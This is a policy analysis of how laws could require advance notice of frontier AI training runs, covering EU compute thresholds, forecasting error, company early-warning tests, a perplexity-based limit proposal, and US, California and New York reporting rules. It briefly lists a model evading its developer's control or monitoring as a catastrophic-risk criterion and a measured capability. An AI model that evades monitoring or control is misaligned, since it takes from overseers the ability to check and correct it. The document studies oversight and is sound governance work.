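The Commission allows a 30% margin of error because training compute is difficult to estimate precisely, for example before training is complete. It expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties.

Erben and colleagues had proposed a stricter procedure, in which providers would report both a model-based and a hardware-based estimate and compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. Across 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so the choice of method can decide whether a model near the threshold appears to cross it. With a difference of that size, the geometric mean would be within a factor of about 1.18 of either estimate, though it could still be wrong if both shared a mistake.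 The Commission asks for only one estimate, which is simpler but leaves the AI Office without a second figure to compare.

### Where forecasts fail

The simplest way for a forecast to fail is for a developer to plan a run just below the threshold and underestimate its compute. If a run estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP uses 30% more compute than planned, it ends at 1.04 × 10^25. With an error of that size, any run estimated above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could end over the 10^25 threshold.

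Developers also extend runs that are going well. A run planned at 8 × 10^24 FLOP reaches the threshold if the developer adds a quarter more data. The extra training would take about three and a half days on the 16,384-chip cluster, so the model could cross the threshold well before the two weeks from the decision to extend the run are over.

Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast than pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. The developer may not know how long the model will keep improving, and generating the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. A forecast that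 applied the usual formula to the training examples would have missed nearly all of the compute.

The Commission's annex doesn't mention by name the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, but the compute used to generate them seems to count under the annex's general rule, and the attempts closely resemble private synthetic data. The annex excludes the compute for training the reward model that scores the attempts, but doesn't say whether the compute for running it counts.

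This uncertainty matters more as post-training grows. Post-training used to take about 1% as much compute as pre-training, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that it took about 20% of the total compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025. With that split, a model that took 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train would use about 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

Synthetic data creates a different problem, because the developer can't be sure how much of it will be usable. Suppose a company plans 8 × 10^24 FLOP of ordinary training and wants a trillion usable tokens of private synthetic text from a model with 400 billion active parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token. If half the text passes the company's quality checks, generation takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the total is 9.6 × 10^24, just below the threshold. If only a tenth passes, generating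 a dataset of the same size takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the total is 1.6 × 10^25, above the threshold.

Erben and colleagues would have excluded the compute used to generate synthetic data from the training total, because a developer can reuse the data for other models and an auditor may not be able to tell which model produced it. They acknowledged that the Act's preamble supports counting it. The Commission followed the preamble for private synthetic data but excluded public synthetic data.

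In distillation, a forecast must leave out the parent's training but include the compute the parent uses to generate private training text.

Merging can take a model over the threshold almost at once. If a company separately trains two models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each and averages their parameters, the merged model has a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although the averaging itself takes hardly any compute. A company that merges models the same afternoon it decides to has no time to give advance notice. Erben and colleagues point out that merging doesn't raise capability in proportion to the compute added. They would count a shared base only once, so if two models each added 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training to a base of 4 × 10^24, the merged model's total would be 8 × 10^24. The Commission's annex doesn't explicitly address shared bases, though counting the same training twice would be hard to justify.

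### How many models cross the thresholds

Companies seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed had reached 10^25 FLOP. It couldn't confidently rule out another 22. Only two of the listed models, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), had numerical estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI labelled the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

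Many of these estimates are rough. Where a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, the result was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it put Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it.

The number of models above compute thresholds should rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, it projects about 10 models in its less aggressive scenario and about 80 in its more aggressive one. It counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one, much as the EU does when they come from the same provider. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects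 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Both projections date from the first half of 2025 and could be well off. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for models above 10^25 had uncertainty ranges spanning 25 to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that it would cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If Epoch AI's median projection is right, even the higher threshold would cover too many models by January 2027.

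A threshold could also move with the industry, for example by being set at one-tenth of the largest known training run. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A moving threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would make advance notice harder because a developer can forecast its own compute much better than a rival's. A rival's announcement could change whether the developer's model will cross the threshold.

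### Whether training compute still tracks capability

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) makes the best-known case against these thresholds. It argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Hooker, who then headed the AI company Cohere's research lab, Cohere For AI, called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and observed that no deployed model yet met the American threshold of 10^26. That observation is out of date, as Epoch AI believes Grok-3 passed the threshold in February 2025.

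Hooker's later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, adds examples of small models beating much larger ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B, where "B" means billion parameters. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports that Hooker found the same trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

These comparisons weaken the case for compute thresholds less than they seem to. They compare parameter counts, but training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. A model with a twentieth of the parameters takes as much compute to train if it learns from twenty times as many tokens. The smaller models that won are also newer than the models they beat, so the examples show that training methods and data have improved, but not that small models match large ones built at the same time.

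Still, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, accept that better methods weaken a fixed threshold. They cite work in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model improved from 45% to 68% on a school mathematics test with about 2% more compute, though they add that small models seem to lack the broader reasoning of large ones. Their main reply is that companies have generally used efficiency gains to build more capable models rather than to reduce compute, so the most advanced models remain well above the threshold.

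*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) raises a different objection, based on inference compute, the compute a model uses when answering. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in pre-training compute. By that rule, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would need about 27 times its normal inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^26. Ord's own example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times its normal inference compute.

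Ord notes that many techniques for using more compute per task stop helping after a point, although OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model without reaching a plateau. Longer computation helps most on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The user or developer also has to pay for it on every question. With 100 times as much compute per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks, so a developer couldn't immediately use the improved model on the same scale.

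Ord's objection applies less to inference compute that developers use during training. A company might have a model reason at length to produce good synthetic data, then train the next model on those data. If the data are private, the European Commission counts the compute that generated them. The compute missing from the EU total is therefore mainly what people use after release.

Heim and Koessler want compute used only as a first filter. They consider it misguided to ask whether capability thresholds are better, since regulators can use both. The AI Office was also cautious about compute. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), which sought views on a compute test for general-purpose models, called training compute an imperfect proxy but "currently the best metric for legal certainty".

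Erben and colleagues would change their minds if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them mainly through post-training that uses little compute, which they say would "invalidate compute-based governance entirely". In 2025 they saw no sign of this, though they acknowledged that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened.

More recent evidence partly supports both sides. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In early 2025, Ord suggested that pre-training might have stopped growing at about the scale of GPT-4, but Grok 4 took more than 20 times as much training compute as GPT-4, so developers have not just kept refining old models.

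But Epoch AI also finds that the best score on its index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute alone doesn't seem to explain that difference, though the figures don't separate the effect of better post-training from that of longer computation when answering. The largest training run also doesn't reliably produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some suspect it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements.

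Training compute still looks adequate for identifying most of the largest new models, but poor for ranking them or for ruling out danger from models below the threshold. It also has an advantage over inference compute for advance notice, because a developer can forecast its training compute, while its customers decide how much compute they will use after training.

As a possible fix, Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long computation. A developer would know before post-training whether it planned to train the model this way, so it could still give early notice. But Ord admits that this rule would be more complex and less clear-cut. Now that reasoning models are common, the rule might also have much the same effect as lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP for everyone, and the AI Office would receive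 far more notices.

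## Notice based on expected capabilities

A developer planning a training run knows roughly how much compute the run will take but much less about what the finished model will be able to do, because it cannot test the model before training it. A law requiring notice of an expected capability, such as skill at serious cyberattacks, would therefore rely on a far less certain forecast than Article 52 does.

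Even after a model is finished, its developer may not know whether it has reached a threshold. The model may do much better with clearer instructions, more time or access to software tools, so a poor test result may understate what it can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, including biological ones.

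Testers can also run out of hard enough tasks. The research group METR measures how long a task AI models can complete. It found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

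### Forecasts in the Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to imposing an anticipatory duty for capabilities. Signatories sort systemic risks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. For each risk with tiers, a signatory must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other providers. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

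The estimate goes into the company's safety framework, which the AI Office receives unredacted. The framework must also describe, in general terms, the safeguards the company would need at each tier. If a company expects to reach a tier in six months, the office can ask whether those safeguards will be ready. An Article 52 notice need only contain a compute estimate, so it wouldn't give the office a basis for asking that.

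Signatories also promise to run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They choose and justify these points themselves, and can define them by time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access. The tests can be automated and needn't meet the Code's full standards for evaluations. Depending on the results, a signatory may have to test more widely or carry out a full risk assessment.

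Suppose a company's best model has reached the second of three tiers for cyberattacks. In January the company puts the chance of reaching the third tier by June at 20%, but tests in April suggest that the model is now likely to reach it by then. Signatories must keep their frameworks up to date, and must reassess them if a likely change in a model's capabilities would seriously undermine them, so the company should revise its forecast. But the Code sets no fixed number of days for the revision, and the company has to send it to the AI Office only once it is confirmed, within five business days. The Code also doesn't require the company to send the April results as they come in.

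The forecasts have other weaknesses. Each company defines its own tiers, so the AI Office may be unable to compare dates across companies, and a company with widely spaced tiers will have fewer crossings to predict. The estimate also concerns the company's models in general, so it needn't identify which model will cross. However, the Code recognises that information about future developments may change. This seems right, since a company that feared punishment for an honest mistake would make its forecast as vague as possible.

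### Early-warning tests in company frameworks

AI companies had already faced the same problem in their own safety frameworks. They usually use an early-warning test, which a model is expected to pass some way before it becomes dangerous. The company then has time to prepare safeguards, provided that the gap between passing the test and becoming dangerous is larger than any improvement in the model between tests.

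Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) shows how a company can choose the margin between a warning level and a dangerous level. Anthropic planned to test a model at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. It aimed to set the warning level so that a model there would need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. If a model fell just short of the warning level, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next test, and it would still need about 1.5 times as much to reach the dangerous level.

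Other companies chose different intervals. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, which would need a buffer of more than sixfold to give the same protection. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for testing whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months, to catch progress from fine-tuning.

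These margins can mean very different amounts of time. Suppose a developer trains at a steady pace, follows Anthropic's original intervals and finds at the end of week three that its model has passed a warning test. The previous test was about five days into the run, when the model had used a quarter as much compute. If the model has only just reached the warning level, it would need six times its current compute to become dangerous, or another 15 weeks of training. If it reached that level just after the previous test, it could become dangerous in about ten days.

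Both figures assume that dangerous abilities grow smoothly with effective compute, which nobody has shown. All three companies have since rewritten their frameworks, but any fixed margin depends on the same assumption. Tests during pre-training may also understate what the model will do after post-training.

The companies' promises to notify outsiders apply at a later stage than their early-warning tests. None covered a model passing such a test, when notice would have given a government the most time. Anthropic's 2024 version promised to notify the US government if a model required stronger protections than the company's standard ones at the time. Google DeepMind's promise applies when a model has reached a critical level. OpenAI's 2023 framework sent test results to an internal advisory group and the company's leadership.

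A legislature could require notice when a model reaches a specified result on a warning test. The date of a test is much easier to prove than the date a company began to expect that its model would reach the threshold. But a company could delay its notice by testing less often or making the warning test harder, so the law would also have to regulate the tests.

### Two proposals for sharing what developers find

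*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting system for AI capabilities that could seriously affect public safety or national security. It resembles the system security researchers use to report software flaws before criminals can exploit them. Developers and others who find evidence of such a capability would report it to a coordinator, through mandatory or voluntary channels. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", the government agencies and companies able to analyse the danger and respond.

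For example, a developer might discover during testing that its model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations. The coordinator could then alert the agency responsible for the electricity grid, which could help operators fix the flaws before the model's release. The process can begin only after someone finds the capability, so the proposal gives early warning of harm but not of the capability.

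*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) covers more kinds of information and more recipients. It calls for organisations that develop or deploy the most advanced systems to report safety-critical information to government, others in the industry and civil society, and to keep it up to date. Other developers could use the reports to manage their own risks, and policymakers could use them to write better-targeted rules.

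The wider proposal could allow earlier notice because a developer could report its plans and risk assessments as well as its discoveries, but it would also spread sensitive information further. A government agency may need to know exactly how a model helps with a cyberattack, while another developer usually needs to know only which ability to test for. O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator is better suited to urgent findings because one office decides who needs to act and what they need to know.

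### How predictable capabilities are

Developers can predict some aspects of a model's performance well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's training loss, a measure of its prediction errors, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of a programming test from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But it acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, which asked models to judge a past decision without being swayed by its outcome, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

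A model's average score across many tasks is easier to forecast than its scores on individual tasks. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) extrapolated scores on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks to models trained with ten times as much compute. Forecasts of the average score were off by about 6 percentage points, and forecasts for individual tasks were off by about 18. A legal threshold would usually concern a particular dangerous ability, so the larger error is probably the better guide. With an error that large, a developer that forecast a score of 40% on a test couldn't be confident that the model would stay below a threshold of 50%.

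Forecasters can also project trends over time, though these can change speed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by 40% that October. A forecaster projecting the index's old trend would have expected an advance to take two years when it took about one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, based on fitting several curves to past data and testing how well each predicted data not used in the fitting.

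The industry trend can also be a poor guide to a single company's progress. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's rather than the whole industry's. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but only in late 2025. A regulator that used the industry curve to predict Anthropic's next model would have expected the speedup too early.

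Individual models can also score well above their own company's trend. Anthropic used its own version of the index to fit a line to the scores of its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, equal to about five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above it.

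Outsiders would have struggled to predict the Mythos jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recounts that Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research but kept the details secret. The company's researchers presumably knew about the advance before it appeared in public scores. This supports requiring developers to notify authorities instead of leaving governments to extrapolate from published results.

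Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In March 2025, Todd projected what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and those projections were also too low.

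Company leaders erred slightly in the other direction. By Todd's estimate, what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. This error would be useful in a warning system, since the authority would get its notice early. But these were public statements, often by people with a commercial interest. A company filing its forecast with a regulator might prefer a later date, particularly if an early one brought extra scrutiny.

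Some forecasts have also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with a detailed scenario they had helped write. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a July update put the figure nearer 75%. At 75%, a development expected after 12 months would arrive after about 16.

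### How much lead time is realistic

The evidence supports a company giving roughly six months to a year's warning that it may reach a new level of capability, if it gives a range of dates rather than a precise one. If a threshold is ten points above today's best score on Epoch AI's index, and that score rises by 14 points a year, the trend reaches the threshold in about eight and a half months. A model that beats the trend by 5.8 points, as Mythos Preview did on Anthropic's version of the index, could reach it in less than four months.

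A company can give firmer notice about a particular model only after testing it, which may leave anywhere from days to a few months of warning. A two-week deadline like Article 52's would therefore work poorly if it ran from the moment a company "knew" that a model would have some ability. The Code's regular forecasts and repeated tests fit the evidence better, though they would be more useful to the AI Office if companies also had to report significant test results promptly.

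### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that lies between compute and capability. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He attributes much of what models can do to better prediction.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. For a text of N tokens, its log-perplexity, also called loss, is:

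log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave each actual token)

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

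Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

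Perplexity is useful for advance notice because a developer can predict loss from smaller models before a large run, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The developer could therefore tell an authority weeks ahead that a model was likely to fall below 0.70. Perplexity would also reflect better training methods, which a count of operations doesn't capture. But it wouldn't show which abilities the model would have. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

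Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and agreeing that loss helps to forecast a model's strength after pre-training. Kaplan objected to using loss for limits mainly because it doesn't capture reinforcement learning, which now produces much of a model's skill. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, and that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

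OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. A notice triggered by loss could have missed nearly all of that progress. It would have worked better in 2026, when OpenAI's pre-training began to improve quickly again.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models, fitting a line that predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the rate at which the best open-weight models improved overall. If the most advanced closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a fixed perplexity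 threshold would let through noticeably stronger models each year unless a regulator kept tightening it.

Kaplan also warns that companies could make their loss look worse without weakening their models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was meant to raise the loss. Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies because they split text into tokens differently and test on different data, though Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. They support the proposal overall, as one part of a wider set of limits.

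Companies should have less reason to game a perplexity threshold if crossing it only required notice, because they would gain little by avoiding a short form. For the same reason, a notice requirement should be less open to Kaplan's remaining objection, that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning riskier, and 凤凰网科技 reports evidence from Anthropic that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

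Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that worry regulators, but a developer can't properly measure the first two until it has trained the model. An authority that wanted both early and informative notice would need a forecast of loss before training and the results of these measurements afterwards.

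## Regular reports of planned and current work

A law can require companies to report to the authority, on fixed dates, what they are training and what they plan to train in the coming months. The deadline then doesn't depend on when a company knew that a model had crossed or would cross the threshold. Outsiders can rarely tell when Article 52's two-week period began, but anyone can check whether a report due on 15 July arrived.

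In 2024 the US government proposed requiring regular reports of planned and current work, but it later abandoned the proposal. California requires regular reports, and New York will from January 2027, but these cover the risks of models a company already uses and the company's ownership, not the models it plans to train.

### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information on an ongoing basis from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" powerful models with possible security risks. These companies had to report current and planned training, who held the finished model's parameters, how they protected those parameters from theft, and how the model performed in red-team tests.

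Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips at their usual 16-bit speed. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 29 days.

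The words "planned" and "intent" mattered in practice because a duty that began only when a model crossed the threshold would probably have produced no reports about general-purpose models. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 operations was Grok-3 in February 2025, a few weeks after the order ended.

### The Commerce Department's proposal

In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to set a reporting schedule for this general duty. A company would have to notify the bureau each quarter if it was carrying out a covered activity or planned to within six months. The deadlines would be 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October.

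There were two covered activities:

- carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, building or coming to possess a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and internal connections faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The network speed was three times the figure in the executive order. The rule would have applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States.

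The first notice could be short. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The questions would cover the same subjects as the executive order, along with anything else relevant to a model's safety and reliability or to national security. For seven quarters after a report, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this each quarter, so it could not stop communicating with the bureau after its first report.

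Suppose a company decided in March to start a large training run on 1 November. Its April report would cover only the period to 15 October, so it would omit the run. The July report would include it, 109 days before training began.

If reports come every R months and cover the next L months, a run planned well in advance first appears in a report between L − R and L months before it starts. Under the Commerce proposal, R was three and L was six, so such a run would have appeared three to six months before it started. If the reports had covered only the next three months, some runs would have first appeared just as they began.

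The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies passed its thresholds and that their reports would take about 5,000 hours a year in total. That is roughly 330 hours per company, or two months' work for one employee, which costs very little compared with a training run.

### Objections and revocation

Business groups and many Republicans objected most strongly to the legal basis. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Commerce had long used the Act to survey defence suppliers, but critics argued that Congress had not meant it to support a permanent system of safety reporting for commercial software.

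Trade associations also complained that quarterly reports were too frequent and the questions too open-ended. They worried about security because the government would hold descriptions of every leading developer's plans and defences in one place.

The argument that reporting is a burden looks weak for companies of this size. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because the proposal did not say how firm an idea had to be before it counted as a plan. A developer may be discussing several possible training runs with different sizes and dates. A cautious company might have listed them all, leaving officials unable to tell which models it would actually build.

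The legal objection never reached a court. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Commerce never issued a final rule. Congress had not passed any law requiring the reports, so revoking the order was enough to end them.

### Federal arrangements in December 2026

No federal law now requires developers to report planned training. The voluntary framework under Trump's June 2026 order concerns access to models before release. An official has since said the framework is final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A government tester who gets a model 30 days before release learns much more about it than a compute forecast could show, but months later than a forecast would arrive.

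In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The companies later agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of these commitments includes telling the government about a planned training run, though an auditor with good access might well learn of one.

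"Voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the White House told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. A company deciding how much to tell officials about its next model has to consider that they may act on what they learn. This is an argument for a legal duty, because under a voluntary system the company that discloses the most runs the greatest risk of government intervention.

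Congress has several bills before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release.
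- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Evaluators working inside a company would probably learn of a large run early, with or without a required notice. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Congress has been slow to act on AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

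### California's definition of a frontier developer

California's SB 53 counts the compute a developer intends to use, so it can cover a company that hasn't yet used 10^26 operations, but not before training starts.

A company that starts a run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 March becomes a frontier developer that day, though the model will not pass 10^26 until halfway through the run. If the company had planned only 8 × 10^25 operations, the law would not yet apply to it. If it decided in May to extend that run to 1.2 × 10^26, it would become a frontier developer then. The law does not yet apply to a company that has reserved chips for a run next month but has never trained a frontier model.

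The law firm Davis Polk points out that California has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement. California must therefore determine for itself which companies should report.

### California's summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 requires regular reports only from large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their frontier models. Under the rule quoted on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. Companies submit them confidentially through a state portal.

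A California Assembly committee analysis describes catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as give expert-level help with a biological weapon or evade its developer's control.

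These summaries can give warning before a model's release, because developers often use models internally first. But if a company uses a model internally for two months before release and reports every three months, a reporting date falls within those two months only about two-thirds of the time. For example, a company that reports on 15 January and 15 April could start using a model on 1 February and release it on 1 April without sending the state a summary in between.

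The summaries also depend on what the company has chosen to assess. A developer can't ignore the risk from internal use entirely, since SB 53 requires its published safety framework to explain how it assesses and manages that risk. But the law doesn't require a summary to list models in training, their expected compute or their completion dates, so a company could file every summary on time without mentioning that it was about to train a model ten times larger than its last.

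That fits the law's general approach. In their Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while officials check those companies' claims. Officials can check claims about an existing model, but the law gives them little to help them prepare for the next one.

The revenue test creates another gap. A start-up with wealthy investors but no revenue could pay for a run of 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler priced at about $70 million, and it would not have to send California any summaries.

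### New York's disclosure statement

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. The revenue threshold for a large frontier developer is the same as California's.

On its face this is the earliest notice in any American state law, but the statement contains nothing about the model. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it must give:

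- the developer's name and every name under which it does business;
- the addresses of its main office and each New York office;
- anyone who owns 5% or more of the company, or has done so in the past five years, if it is privately held.

Davis Polk adds that the statement must include contact details for official inquiries. The developer renews it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. A company that files in January 2027 could therefore train several models before its next statement without telling the office about any of them.

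It is also unclear how the rule applies to newcomers. Wiley's summary defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model. Even under California's wider wording, a company qualifies only when it begins training. The rule requires filing before development, but a company planning its first frontier model would not yet be a developer who has to file.

The statement is more useful as a register of which companies should be sending reports and whom to call, so New York will be able to notice when a report is missing. Large developers must also send the office summaries of internal-use risk every three months. Davis Polk says the office has to agree to any other schedule, whereas in California the developer only has to propose a reasonable one and inform the state.

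The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its statement. A year's delay would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

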